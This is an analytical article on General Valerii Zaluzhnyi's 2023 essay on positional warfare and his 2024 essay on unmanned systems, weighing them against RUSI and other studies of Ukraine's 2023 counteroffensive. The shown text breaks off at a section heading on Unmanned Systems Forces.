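# Valerii Zaluzhnyi's essays on drones, AI and autonomous systems in war

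## Why did Zaluzhnyi say in November 2023 that the front had stopped moving?

Valerii Zaluzhnyi is a Ukrainian general who commanded his country's armed forces from July 2021 to February 2024, including the first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion. In his last months as commander, he published two essays on how technology was changing the war. In the first, which The Economist ran in November 2023, he explained why the front had stopped moving. In the second, which CNN ran in February 2024, he called for operations built around unmanned systems.

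Zaluzhnyi was born in 1973, trained as an officer in independent Ukraine and never served in the Soviet army. He commanded at every level from platoon to brigade, and one of his first steps as commander-in-chief was to let soldiers at the front return fire without permission from their superiors. By the end of 2022 his troops had held Kyiv, driven the Russians out of most of the Kharkiv region and forced them to withdraw from the city of Kherson.

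Ukraine began its 2023 counteroffensive in June, attacking southwards to cut the strip of occupied land that joins Russia to Crimea. According to *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, twelve brigades were to break through on a 30 km front and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days, fast enough to face only six Russian regiments. The first assaults failed, and Russia had time to use all 105,000 of its troops in the sector. By mid-September Ukrainian commanders had accepted that they would not break through even to Tokmak. *Ukraine confirms its counter-offensive has failed* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, puts the advance at 17 km after five months of fighting.

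Watling and his co-authors put much of the blame on late deliveries, short training and optimistic planning. Zaluzhnyi, writing that autumn, looked for the cause in conditions on the battlefield.

### The terms he used

The Economist published a long essay, a shorter op-ed and an interview together. The long essay, Zaluzhnyi's *Modern Positional Warfare and How to Win in It*, rests on the distinction between positional warfare, in which both sides keep attacking but the front line barely moves, and manoeuvre warfare, in which forces break through and then move fast enough to change the line substantially. A positional war can still turn back into one of manoeuvre. In *Positional Warfare in Alexander Svechin's Strategy*, Garicano, Mappes and Kagan (2024) trace the idea of positional warfare to Svechin, a Soviet theorist whose 1926 book influenced both the Russian and the Ukrainian militaries,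 and complain that Western military thought has never defined it well. Zaluzhnyi used a stronger word, "stalemate", in the interview but not in the long essay, and President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly rebuked him for it.

Zaluzhnyi also refers to electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating the enemy's radio, radar and satellite navigation signals, and protecting one's own. Counter-battery fire, another of his terms, means finding and striking the enemy's artillery.

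Unmanned systems, commonly called drones, can be remotely controlled or autonomous. A person steers a remotely controlled drone over a communications link and decides what it strikes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The difference matters in a war with widespread jamming, because a jammer can defeat a remotely controlled drone by breaking its link, while a machine that no longer needs the link can keep operating.

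### What he meant by parity

Zaluzhnyi argues that the two sides had reached military parity. He describes, under five headings, a front where each side could stop the other from using its advantages, so neither could gather enough superiority in one place to break through. This was true even though, by his own figures, Russia had more aircraft, more guns and far more people to mobilise.

He compares this with the trench war of 1914–1918, which had already prompted a similar theory. According to Garicano and colleagues, Svechin blamed that war's static fronts partly on technology that both sides had. Railways carried a defender's reserves to a threatened sector faster than attackers on foot could push through the gap.

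Zaluzhnyi lists air power first. Ukraine entered the war with 120 tactical aircraft, only 40 of them usable, and 33 medium- and short-range anti-aircraft missile battalions, 18 of them with fully serviceable equipment. Western deliveries improved the air defences considerably. He counts more than 550 Russian air-defence systems destroyed and Russian aircraft losses roughly equal to a whole air army. Russia still kept a significant advantage in the air, which he names as one of the main things holding his troops back.

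But Russia could not turn that advantage into control of the sky. Ukrainian air defences pushed its pilots back to long range, where their strikes were less effective. In the op-ed, reprinted as *Zaluzhny: Positional War is a Russian Trap*, he adds that Russian defences did the same to Ukrainian pilots. Because manned aircraft could no longer fly where armies needed them, Russian drones took over much of the reconnaissance and many of the strikes.

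### The minefield that closes again

Zaluzhnyi writes that Russian mine barriers on the most important axes were dense and 15 to 20 km deep. That figure probably describes a whole defended zone containing many minefields. In *Stormbreak*, an earlier RUSI study, Watling and Reynolds (2023) put the textbook depth of a single Russian minefield at 120 metres and report that the Russians tried to increase it to 500 metres after the first clashes. Even 500 metres was far more than Ukraine's explosive line charges, which blow a narrow lane through a minefield, could clear quickly.

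His account of why the mines worked so well is a chain of events:

1. A clearing team moves up and starts to open a lane.
2. A Russian reconnaissance drone spots the team.
3. Artillery fires on the position that the drone has found.
4. If the team opens the lane anyway, the Russians close it from a distance with Zemledeliye, a launcher that fires fresh mines into the gap.

The attackers then have to start again with less equipment. Watling and colleagues report that the corps that led the assault had only ten demining vehicles, which overheated after sustained ploughing, and that Russian units concentrated anti-tank missiles on them.

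The best-documented breach took place at the village of Novodarivka on 4 June 2023. Watling and Reynolds reconstructed it from participants' accounts, satellite images and unpublished video. Ukrainian engineers fired two line charges and blew two six-metre-wide lanes. In the first lane, several armoured trucks sank into boggy ground and blocked the way, then two Russian tanks appeared and knocked out the vehicles one after another. The ground in the second lane was firmer, but when two more tanks attacked, the column sped up and left the cleared path, and mines immobilised every vehicle in the company. Russian artillery began to fire accurately only after that. Some infantry reached the village on foot, and Ukrainian forces eventually took it, but they lost two companies' worth of equipment.

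That only partly fits the chain Zaluzhnyi described, since mud and hidden tanks did most of the damage. The wider record is closer to his account. Watling and colleagues reviewed footage of many attempts and found the same pattern in company after company: the lead vehicle stopped, those behind hit mines as they tried to turn or pass, and Russian artillery shelled the cluster. They also report that artillery scattered new mines, which made it very dangerous to bring supplies through the lanes at night. The chain should also include tanks, helicopters and anti-tank missiles, but the evidence supports its beginning and end well.

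Ukrainian units learned to attack more carefully, using small infantry groups and taking few losses. *Stormbreak* estimates that they advanced 700 to 1,200 metres every five days, which gave the Russians time to reset their defences. Zaluzhnyi stresses that Ukraine's own mines and drones were no less effective against Russian attackers.

### The jammed shell and the scarce rocket

His second explanation begins with artillery. He estimated that artillery and missile forces carried out 60 to 80 per cent of all fire missions, so each side prioritised finding and destroying the other's guns. Ukraine gained a clear advantage in this when the first Western guns arrived in 2022. One of its best weapons was Excalibur, a GPS-guided American 155 mm shell that worked well against self-propelled guns and artillery-locating radars.

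The Russians adapted by spreading their guns out, firing from maximum range and bringing in new jammers, including a system called Pole-21. Excalibur depends on a satellite signal, and it lost its precision under jamming. Watling and colleagues report that it was about 70 per cent effective at the start of the conflict, but by August 2023 it hit the designated point only 6 per cent of the time, worse than unguided shells. These figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, which collaborated on the study, so they show how large a loss its commander-in-chief had in mind but don't independently confirm what he had written.

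With the shells failing, Ukraine turned to HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher of guided rockets, and used a significant part of its rockets on Russian guns. That left fewer for headquarters and supply lines far behind the front, which Ukraine had been hitting with the same rockets. During the counteroffensive it had about seven a day for the entire theatre, and Russia could absorb the loss of guns at that rate. Russia was also bringing old towed artillery out of storage to increase its firepower, and attacking Ukrainian guns with Lancet drones, which circle until their operators find a target.

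These efforts gave Ukraine what Zaluzhnyi calls a "notional parity", in which it fired fewer but more accurate shots against a larger number of Russian guns. Two months earlier, Watling and Reynolds had been more optimistic, describing counter-battery fire as an essential Ukrainian advantage, though one that would last only as long as the supply of barrels and shells. The later RUSI study gives a reason for the switch to rockets that Zaluzhnyi leaves out. The minefields kept Ukrainian guns too far back to reach much of the Russian artillery, because the lanes through them were too narrow and exposed to Lancets.

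### Jammers, reserves and time

Electronic warfare is both a link in that chain and a factor in its own right. Russia made it a separate branch of its forces in 2009 and has since adopted about 60 types of modern equipment, alongside small jammers for use in the trenches. About 65 per cent of Ukraine's jamming stations at the start of the invasion were Soviet-made. *Stormbreak* shows how much jamming affected drones near the village of Rivnopil. When Russian jamming was active, Ukrainian drones could not get through and their crews usually kept them back. Once, when the jamming lapsed, five converted farm drones, each carrying four rocket-propelled grenades, destroyed or seriously damaged seven tanks, but none of the drones returned.

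Zaluzhnyi is not quite consistent about electronic warfare. He writes that Russia keeps a significant superiority in it, and a few paragraphs later that the two sides have practically reached parity. Both statements can be true only if parity means that each side can disrupt the other's weapons. Ukraine had fewer modern jammers, but it was deploying a national system, Pokrova, that could suppress satellite navigation along the whole front or feed false positions to Russian missiles and drones.

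Zaluzhnyi is blunter about his own side when he discusses reserves. Russia had almost three times as many people to mobilise but had not turned them into a decisive superiority at the front. Vladimir Putin feared the political risk of a general mobilisation before a presidential election, and the army could not train or equip enough of the men it called up. Ukraine could not take advantage of Russia's difficulties because Russian missiles could reach its training grounds, soldiers at the front had little prospect of rotation, and gaps in the law let people avoid service.

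If neither side could break through, the war would be long, and Zaluzhnyi thought a long war favoured Russia. Russia had built up stocks beforehand, and its arms industry was raising output despite sanctions. Ukraine depended on deliveries from its partners and used them up too quickly to build a reserve, while those partners needed at least a year to start large-scale production, and two years for some weapons. In Svechin's theory, too, a large country has the territory and industry to sustain a positional front, while a small one comes to depend on outside help. Zaluzhnyi therefore treated the static front as a danger to the Ukrainian state, though it might have looked like a successful defence at the time.

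### The way out, and how much of it was drones

Zaluzhnyi wanted to get the war moving again. He ends the op-ed by saying that new approaches "can turn this war of position back into one of manoeuvre". One sentence in the closing summary of the long essay's English text reverses this, as though Ukraine needed to avoid a change from positional to manoeuvre war. It looks like a slip in drafting or translation, since the rest of the essay contradicts it.

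The remedies follow the five factors.

| Factor | Main remedies | Role of Ukrainian drones |
|---|---|---|
| Air power | Massed cheap decoy and attack drones; drones with nets to catch Russian drones; false radar signals to keep bombers at a distance; strobe lights and jammers against drones | Central |
| Minefields | Laser sensors; smoke; damaged vehicles driven without crews; jet engines, water cannon, explosives and tunnelling machines to clear or pass under mines; anti-drone guns | None |
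| Counter-battery fire | Strike drones working with reconnaissance; ground-based antennas to strengthen GPS; deception; better use of artillery-locating equipment | One of four measures |
| Electronic warfare | Jamming from drones during assaults; shared data on signals and drones; allies' signals intelligence; more production at home and abroad | One of seven measures |
| Reserves | A single register of people liable for service; a larger reserve; wider training; placements for new soldiers in experienced units | None |

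The most ambitious proposal is to mass decoys and armed drones in one formation, so that Russian crews could not tell how many real threats they faced. If the crews fired at everything, they would overload their defences and reveal the positions of their launchers and radars. Drones would also carry out jamming to cover infantry and armour as they attacked.

Zaluzhnyi also proposed two remedies that apply to more than one problem in the table. The first was a single information environment, in which commanders would share one current picture of the battlefield and decide faster than their opponents. The second was for Ukraine to make more of its own weapons, above all longer-range missiles to hit depots and supply routes, which would ease the ammunition shortage and its dependence on partners.

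The long essay lists 25 measures under the five factors, and on a rough count nine of them concern drones. Four use Ukrainian drones, four blind or jam Russian drones, and one is meant to stop Ukrainian units from jamming their own. The other sixteen cover subjects such as mine clearance, navigation signals, intelligence and managing manpower. Reports at the time differed in emphasis. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Commander-in-Chief names ways out of positional war* (2023) led with modern technology for commanding troops and with stockpiles of mainly Ukrainian-made weapons. Hird, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2023*, a daily report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, presented better drones as Zaluzhnyi's route to air superiority.

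The op-ed supports both readings, but the second identifies its oddest feature, which is that air power is the first priority and yet none of the measures for achieving it is an aircraft. In June he had compared advancing without modern fighters such as the F-16 to fighting with bows and arrows, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zaluzhnyi: Ukraine must escape from 'trap' of prolonged war*. He does not explain the change of emphasis, but time is a likely reason, since Ukraine could get cheap drones sooner than aircraft. He estimated that expanding aircraft production could take two years, and Watling and colleagues judge that nobody could have built a Ukrainian air force able to support troops under Russian air defences in time for the 2023 offensive.

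Zaluzhnyi takes the need for ammunition for granted, saying at the outset that his five factors only complement missiles, shells and guns. Ammunition ran short during the counteroffensive, when supply on the main axis peaked at about 70 rounds per gun per day and at times fell to 10. More drones would not have made up for that shortage by themselves, nor would they have cleared the mines or trained the reserves. Zaluzhnyi made unmanned systems central only three months later, in his CNN essay.

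Zaluzhnyi does not mention artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons in the November essay. The closest he comes is ordinary automation, such as a system to record citizens' military training and another, called Graphite, that transmits and displays data on the flight of small drones. He does not discuss how the massed drones would navigate or who would choose their targets. His measures against mines do not include image-recognition software, which Watling and Reynolds had recommended in September for mapping minefields from the air.

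## Did Zaluzhnyi call the war a stalemate, and was his diagnosis right?

Zaluzhnyi used the word "stalemate" only in the interview that appeared beside his essay on 1 November 2023. In The Economist's *Ukraine's commander-in-chief on the breakthrough he needs to beat Russia*, he says that the battlefield reminds him of the First World War and that both armies have reached "the level of technology that puts us into a stalemate". He adds, "There will most likely be no deep and beautiful breakthrough." In its subheading, the magazine went a little further and wrote that he admitted the war itself was at a stalemate.

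He also explained how he came to this view. An army of Ukraine's standard should have covered 30 km a day as it broke through. When his troops got stuck, he suspected their commanders and replaced some of them, then suspected the soldiers and moved some of those too, but neither change helped. He then had his staff find a 1941 study of breaching fortified lines by the Soviet general P. S. Smirnov, which he had seen as a student, and recognised his own situation before he was halfway through it. A visit to Avdiivka, an eastern town that Russia was attacking with two armies, persuaded him that the enemy had the same problem. He saw 140 Russian vehicles burning on the monitors there, all destroyed within four hours of coming into artillery range.

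In the same interview, Zaluzhnyi said he had expected to stop Russia by inflicting heavy losses. "That was my mistake," he said. He put the Russian dead at 150,000 or more and said such losses would have ended the war in any other country. Ukraine therefore could not count on holding its line until Russia gave up, and he feared that it would eventually run out of people who could fight.

He did not think the deadlock was permanent. He compared the breakthrough Ukraine needed to the invention of gunpowder, though he expected it to come from combining existing technologies. Until then, he wanted Ukraine to stay on the offensive, even if it moved only a few metres a day.

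### The quarrel over the word

American politicians took up the remark first, because Congress was arguing over further aid to Ukraine. New Kontinent's *Ukraine's Gen. Valery Zaluzhnyy wants more weapons from the West*, a reprint of a Politico report, quotes J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator who wanted to end military aid. Vance said on 2 November that the war was always going to end in a negotiated settlement with Russia holding some Ukrainian territory, and that he had been saying so for a year. Most senators in both parties still wanted to help Ukraine. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Stalemate Is Not Checkmate in Ukraine* (2023) reports that some members of Congress treated Zaluzhnyi's article as proof that Ukraine could not win. The White House concluded that American support mattered all the more.

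In Kyiv, Ihor Zhovkva, a deputy head of the president's office, criticized Zaluzhnyi for speaking out. Zhovkva said on television that soldiers who discussed the front in public made the aggressor's job easier, according to Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky's administration official criticizes Commander-in-Chief Zaluzhnyi's comments in press*, which dates the appearance to both 3 and 4 November. He added that a senior official from an allied country had called him in a panic to ask whether Ukraine was really at a "dead end". The newspaper objects that Zaluzhnyi never said "dead end", but OSW used the same phrase for his remark, so the difference may be one of translation.

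The New York Times called Zhovkva's comments a "striking public rebuke". It saw another sign of a rift in the 3 November dismissal of Viktor Khorenko, who commanded Ukraine's special operations forces under Zaluzhnyi. The president's office gave no reason for the dismissal. Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy's reproaches to Zaluzhnyi mean fissure in Ukrainian leadership* (2023) summarises the Times report. Its headline attributes the reproaches to Zelensky, but the words it cites are Zhovkva's.

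At a press conference on 4 November with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, Zelensky said that people were tired and opinions differed, "but there is no stalemate" (DW, 2023). He also denied that any American or EU leader was pressing him to negotiate. Meduza's *Zelensky says war not 'at stalemate,' contrasting recent statement by Ukraine's commander-in-chief* (2023) gives his reasoning: Russia controlled the sky, Ukraine would not throw its soldiers away, and F-16s and air defences at the front would help. The Kremlin also denied that there was a deadlock.

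The two men also disagreed about the remedy. Zelensky was waiting for the F-16s, while Zaluzhnyi had just told The Economist that they would be less useful than they would have been a year earlier, partly because Russia had improved its air defences.

### His account of the rift in 2026

Zaluzhnyi did not blame Zelensky in 2023. He first spoke publicly about a deep rift in February 2026, two years after Zelensky dismissed him, in AP's *Former army chief seen as Zelenskyy's top rival*. He said he had planned to gather Ukraine's forces into a "single fist" for the drive south to the Sea of Azov, but that the plan failed because Zelensky and other officials would not commit the resources and commanders spread the troops over a wide area. Two anonymous Western defence officials supported his account of how the offensive departed from the plan.

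He also alleged that dozens of agents from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, had raided his office in September 2022 to intimidate him. The SBU denied searching the office, and Zelensky's office declined to comment. A poll the month before he made the allegation had put Zaluzhnyi ahead of Zelensky in a hypothetical election, by 23 per cent to 20, so each had a political interest in who took the blame.

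A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Zaluzhnyi now blames Zelenskyy for the counteroffensive. He wasn't always so sure* (2026) compared Zaluzhnyi's claims with earlier reporting. It found that the plan existed, but that Zelensky redirected resources rather than withholding them. In late May 2023, Zelensky split the Western ammunition evenly between the southern front and General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who wanted to retake Bakhmut and received five of the twelve new brigades. Syrskyi disputes the brigade count and says he had only two. Zaluzhnyi shares responsibility, since he chose to attack on three axes when the Americans wanted one, and later sent marines across the Dnipro against their advice. Another general, Oleksandr Komarenko, says Zaluzhnyi's own concept included a diversionary attack at Bakhmut.

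The 2026 account is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023. He had described a battlefield on which sensors could find any concentration of troops and precision weapons could destroy it. Twelve brigades massed in a single force would have been such a concentration, and he told the AP that the plan also needed tactical surprise. If that force could have reached the sea, technology had not made a breakthrough impossible by the summer of 2023. Perhaps parity only made a breakthrough harder, but then the number of brigades and their orders are also part of the explanation.

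### Positional war or stalemate?

Analysts disagreed about what Zaluzhnyi had claimed, partly because they were reading different texts. The Institute for the Study of War relied on the long essay. Ukrinform's *Zaluzhnyi's essay not about stalemate but how to restore maneuver* reports the institute's view that he explained why the war had become positional and what could get it moving again, and that he never suggested Ukraine could not succeed. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former defence minister, likewise argued in Euromaidan Press' *Ex-Minister Zagorodnyuk* that the article was about the technological changes Ukraine needed for victory.

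Kasapoglu (2023), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, written for the Hudson Institute, also drew on the interview and concluded that Zaluzhnyi had acknowledged a stalemate. Kasapoglu thought the facts supported this view, since Ukraine had breached Russia's first line in only one place and Russia had needed months to take Bakhmut. He saw little prospect of a breakthrough without at least local air superiority. He was less convinced by the comparison with the First World War, because both sides could now strike far behind the front. He also took literally Zaluzhnyi's remark, which The Economist describes as sardonic, that four months should have been enough to reach Crimea.

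Bielieskov (2023), in *Ukraine's top general believes technology can defeat Putin's Russia*, regretted that talk of a rift had drawn attention away from Zaluzhnyi's technological programme. He valued the programme for not relying on any single wonder weapon. An article in Foreign Policy in early 2024 was more sceptical of such programmes and warned that overestimating drones and artificial intelligence could entrench the stalemate that Ukraine needed to break.

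Hans Petter Midttun, a former Norwegian defence attaché in Ukraine, read the essay as a veiled complaint about Western aid. In *Is the West's slow-walk strategy dooming Ukraine?* (Euromaidan Press), he argues that slow, piecemeal deliveries helped to make the war positional, and that Zaluzhnyi implied this by stressing urgency and the limits of Western industry. Zaluzhnyi did not go that far when he told The Economist that late deliveries had given Russia time to build its defences but were not the main cause of Ukraine's predicament. Midttun also writes that Zaluzhnyi never used the term "stalemate", but Zaluzhnyi did use it in the interview, though not in the essay.

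In their paper on Svechin, Garicano and colleagues define a stalemate as a war in which neither side can make further progress. In a positional war, an army can use the static front to wear down the enemy's reserves or build up its own for a later breakthrough. Even in the interview, Zaluzhnyi was describing a positional war, since he thought that new means could restore movement and that Russia would benefit if nothing changed. If one side can win by carrying on, the war is not strictly a stalemate. Kasapoglu used "stalemate" more loosely, for a front on which neither army could advance far, and in that sense he reported the interview correctly.

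Svechin's theory gives less support to Zaluzhnyi's wish to keep attacking. Svechin advised commanders to hold a positional front with as few troops as possible and save the rest for a reserve. He also warned against the "illusion" of preparing an offensive on sectors where an army can only defend. Watling and colleagues similarly judge that committing the reserves late in the 2023 offensive was, in hindsight, probably a mistake, because it left Ukraine short of cohesive units.

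### Did technology freeze the front?

Zaluzhnyi blamed battlefield conditions because replacing commanders and reshuffling soldiers had made no difference. That is weak evidence, since the new commanders had the same undertrained brigades, the same shortage of shells and much the same plan. Svechin counted technological parity as only one cause of positional fronts, alongside material shortages, the aims of the two sides and allies who hold back resources for their own purposes.

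The RUSI study by Watling and colleagues has the fullest evidence for other causes. Between the autumn of 2022 and June 2023, Russia's force in Ukraine grew from about 200,000 to 420,000 people, and its artillery from 1,350 pieces to 2,750. Ukrainian planners blamed the Russian collapse around Kharkiv in 2022 on low morale, when the real cause was a lack of troops, and they hoped that a violent first attack would cause another collapse. Their assault troops had five weeks of basic training and perhaps a month of training together, while proper preparation takes about eight months, according to the study. Ukraine had so few trained staff officers that its largest attacks involved a single battalion. The Russians also knew from leaks where the offensive would come and roughly when.

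The RUSI study concludes that Ukraine could have broken through to Tokmak if it had achieved the concentration and speed in the original plan, but that sending more companies south would probably not have added much, given the width of the front there. Oleh Semenenko, deputy head of a Ukrainian military research institute, wrote in March 2026 that modelling showed three or four more brigades would not have reached even the nearest objectives. Neither source is neutral. The RUSI study is, in its own words, "not an impartial piece of analysis", and Semenenko was rebutting Zaluzhnyi on behalf of an institute that belongs to the armed forces Syrskyi now commands.

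Other accounts also give weight to defences and execution. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Perseverance and Adaptation* (2023), described steady gains in a set-piece battle against a heavily entrenched force. CNAS's *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine* (2023) cites Russia's layered defences and tolerance of losses, as well as Ukraine's uncoordinated first attacks and the late arrival of Western weapons. According to a Washington Post reconstruction carried by The Spokesman-Review, Zaluzhnyi halted the massed armoured assaults on the fourth day and sent infantry forward in groups of about ten. This saved lives and vehicles but gave up the speed the plan depended on. The slow advance was therefore partly his choice, though he made it after seeing what had happened to the armoured columns.

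Stephen Biddle of Columbia University had questioned the importance of new technology three months before the essay appeared. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), he argues that armies adapt to new weapons by jamming them, spreading out and taking cover, so results change much less than the weapons do. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113 per cent of its tanks in 1943 alone. He estimates that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First, and sees this as a gradual rise.

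The artillery estimate depends on Ukrainian figures for Russian losses and on an assumption that artillery caused 85 per cent of them. Biddle's figures also measure how deadly weapons are, whereas Zaluzhnyi was more concerned with whether an army could mass without being seen. The two agree on a good deal, since countermeasures that cancel out new weapons can produce parity. By April 2026 a Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) was arguing, contrary to Biddle's view, that developments in Ukraine together amounted to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how armies fight.

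The RUSI study that strongly criticises the preparations also provides the best support for Zaluzhnyi. It reports that both sides got more out of drones in defence than in attack. An army that stays put can more easily keep its own drones and jammers from interfering with each other. Its drones also work close to their own antennas and far from the enemy's jammers, while attackers have to expose themselves and soon outrun their decoys. When Ukrainian marines crossed the Dnipro at Krynky in late 2023, there were about three days in which a much larger force could have followed. Commanders did not send one because they could not have kept it supplied under constant observation and fire.

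This suggests an explanation other than parity, which is that the technology favours whoever is defending. If parity froze the front, a side that gained a clear advantage should have been able to break through. With technology that favours the defender, even that side might make only slow progress.

### How the front has moved since 2023

Russia did gain an advantage. In an essay cited in The Economist's *Ukraine is now struggling to cling on, not to win*, Watling explains that Ukraine ran short of air-defence interceptors, which allowed Russian reconnaissance drones to keep a dense, continuous watch. The drones guided missiles and other drones onto Ukrainian guns, and glide bombs onto the troops in front of those guns. Russia was also firing twice as many shells as Ukraine. Even so, it advanced slowly, in small units that often rode motorcycles because tanks were too easy to spot.

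By May 2025 Russia had retaken all 14 villages that Ukraine recaptured in the 2023 counteroffensive, according to Euromaidan Press. In February 2026 AP described "slow, steady gains" by Russian forces across the eastern front. In March Euromaidan Press wrote that Ukraine had spent two years slowly retreating.

Zelensky was right to reject the word "stalemate", because the front has kept moving in one direction, against Ukraine. The fighting has not been manoeuvre warfare either. Zaluzhnyi was right that there would be no deep breakthrough and that a long positional war would favour Russia. His explanation that parity prevented manoeuvre is less convincing, because Russia's advantages in shells and surveillance ended that parity without restoring manoeuvre.

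## What did the February 2024 CNN essay propose, and what came of it?

On 1 February 2024, three months after his essay on positional warfare, Zaluzhnyi published a second essay, arguing that Ukraine should centre its way of fighting on unmanned systems. The full text, *On the Modern Design of Military Operations in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, is seven pages long and written like a staff paper. CNN ran a shorter version as an opinion piece titled *Ukraine’s army chief*. Journalists were already reporting that Zelensky was about to dismiss him.

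The argument starts from shortages. Western military aid was shrinking, and Ukraine's partners were running out of shells and air-defence missiles. Carey's *Ukraine must adapt to a reduction in Western military aid*, CNN's own analysis of the essay, notes that the United States had failed to agree on a new aid package. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 1, 2024* (Bailey, Wolkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Union had promised a million shells by March 2024 and had delivered 330,000 by January. Russia could mobilise far more people, and sanctions had not stopped its arms factories. Poor regulation and partial monopoly in Ukraine's own arms industry held back ammunition production and made the country more dependent on its allies.

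Zaluzhnyi concluded that Ukraine had to seek its advantage in cheap, rapidly developing weapons. He called unmanned systems, together with other advanced weapons, "almost the only tool" for getting out of positional warfare. In November, he had presented drones as one remedy among many and given them no part in clearing mines. He does not mention mines in the February essay, so he never explains how drones would get troops through the minefields that had stopped them in 2023.

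The short version is a fair summary of the problem but leaves out much of the plan.

| | Seven-page essay | CNN's short version |
|---|---|---|
| Role of unmanned systems | "Almost the only tool" for leaving positional warfare | "The best way" to avoid being drawn into it |
| Conditions for success | Five | None listed |
| Kinds of operation | Ten | Six, some of them only as aims |
| New system of rearmament | Six parts | Mentioned, without its parts |
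| Time needed to build it | "Up to five months" | "Five months" |

### Planning backwards from conditions

Zaluzhnyi described traditional plans as built around space and time, setting which line the troops should reach and by when. He wanted planners to start with the conditions that would decide an operation, then work out which tasks and effects would create them, and only then choose the means. For example, to stop Russian troops from moving, planners might decide to close a supply road. The effect they need is that trucks stop using it, and drones might achieve that as well as artillery.

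The essay lists five decisive conditions:

1. Absolute superiority in the air, especially at the heights that matter for strikes, reconnaissance and supply.
2. An enemy who can no longer attack or defend.
3. Greater mobility for Ukrainian troops and none for the enemy's.
4. Safe access to certain lines, and control of important ground.
5. An enemy who can neither recover lost positions nor reinforce.

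Zaluzhnyi admits that these conditions look conservative, but writes that the means had changed, since the older weapons were increasingly "a dream" for Ukraine. The conditions are also extremely demanding. An army that had met the first two would have nearly won already, and he does not estimate how many drones that would take.

Zaluzhnyi proposes four preparatory operations. One creates a "digital field", which he does not define but probably means the shared, live picture of the battlefield he had asked for in November. Another controls the "radio-electronic situation", meaning who can use the airwaves. The third combines attack drones with cyberattacks, and the fourth is logistics. He says Ukraine was already learning to conduct all four.

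He is more tentative about the six operations that would act on the enemy directly. They would damage Russia's economy, isolate and wear down its forces, search for and strike targets with robots, control a crisis area with robots, use attacks to put psychological pressure on the enemy, and defend "contactlessly". The short version omits the two robotic operations and the contactless defence.

### What a "robotic search and strike operation" would need

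Zaluzhnyi names this operation but doesn't describe it. Elsewhere in the essay, he says unmanned systems should provide a live view of the battlefield day and night in all weather, fresh intelligence for each strike, and accurate fire at the front and far behind it. Those requirements show roughly what the operation would involve.

Reconnaissance drones with thermal cameras would have to stay over the area around the clock, with replacements ready whenever one ran low on battery or the Russians shot it down. Armed drones would have to arrive before the target moved. Both kinds would need steady resupply. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, before anyone had tried to run whole operations this way.

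The operation would also need many people. Crews would fly in shifts, and someone would have to watch the video, distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, and order the strike. Technicians would prepare and arm the drones, and drivers would bring the drones and explosives forward.

The most fragile part is the communications link. Video has to reach the crew and commands the drone, often through a relay, while Russian forces try to jam the signal. At Rivnopil in 2023, Ukrainian drones could not get through while the jammers were on. Zaluzhnyi therefore treats the digital field and control of the airwaves as separate operations, since without them the robots can neither search nor strike.

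### Not an essay about artificial intelligence

Neither version mentions artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons. The long essay predicts lower Ukrainian losses because of "the possibility of remote control". The short one makes the same point, and neither gives figures. The word "robotic" appears only in the long version and does not specify whether a person or a machine decides to strike.

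The first press reports did not present the essay as being about AI either. Carey wrote about "remote-controlled drones", and Bailey and colleagues wrote about drones, unmanned systems and the integration of systems. The AI label probably comes from hindsight. Zaluzhnyi has often written and spoken about AI as ambassador, and people can easily read those views into this earlier essay, especially since it mentions "robotic" operations.

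### Five months to rearm

To carry out these operations, Zaluzhnyi wanted a new "state system of technological rearmament". Its six parts were research, production and maintenance, training and the sharing of combat experience, the use of forces, flexible financing, and logistics. He estimated that building the system, "with the required volume of production", could take up to five months. Ukraine would need that time to draw up unit structures, staff and equip the units, train people, build infrastructure and write doctrine.

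The five-month timeline was optimistic, and Zaluzhnyi gives a reason to doubt it when he writes that each of the six parts would probably need separate research. Five months from publication ended at the beginning of July 2024, but he never says what volume of production was required, so nobody can tell exactly when Ukraine reached it.

Within a week, on 8 February, Zelensky replaced Zaluzhnyi with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of the land forces. In his address that evening, *Starting today, a new management team takes over the leadership* (2024), Zelensky said Ukraine had failed to achieve its goals on land in 2023 and that a feeling of stagnation in the south had affected the public mood. He wanted better troop rotation, a more technologically advanced army and generals who knew the front. He also complained that Avdiivka should not have to wait for drones while generals found out which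 warehouses they were stuck in.

Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in the president's office, gave similar reasons, including the need for high-tech solutions, in RBC-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy's team explains reasons behind Zaluzhnyi's dismissal* (2024). The need for high-tech solutions is a strange reason to remove Zaluzhnyi, since he had published a plan for them a week earlier. OSW's *Zelensky dismisses General Zaluzhnyi* (2024) notes that the president gave no direct reason and did not hold him responsible for any particular failure. In a statement quoted by DW, Zaluzhnyi mentioned an "important and serious conversation" with Zelensky and a decision to change tactics and strategy on the battlefield. He wrote that the tasks of 2024 differed from those of 2022, so everyone had to adapt.

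The essay probably did not cause Zaluzhnyi's dismissal, because reports that he would be dismissed appeared before it was published. He and Zelensky disagreed over mobilisation, but do not seem to have disagreed much about drones. In December, Zaluzhnyi had said that the General Staff wanted to call up 450,000 to 500,000 people, and Zelensky had resisted. In the essay, Zaluzhnyi wrote that state institutions could not fill the army's ranks without "unpopular measures", which Carey took as a criticism of the politicians.

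### The Unmanned Systems Forces

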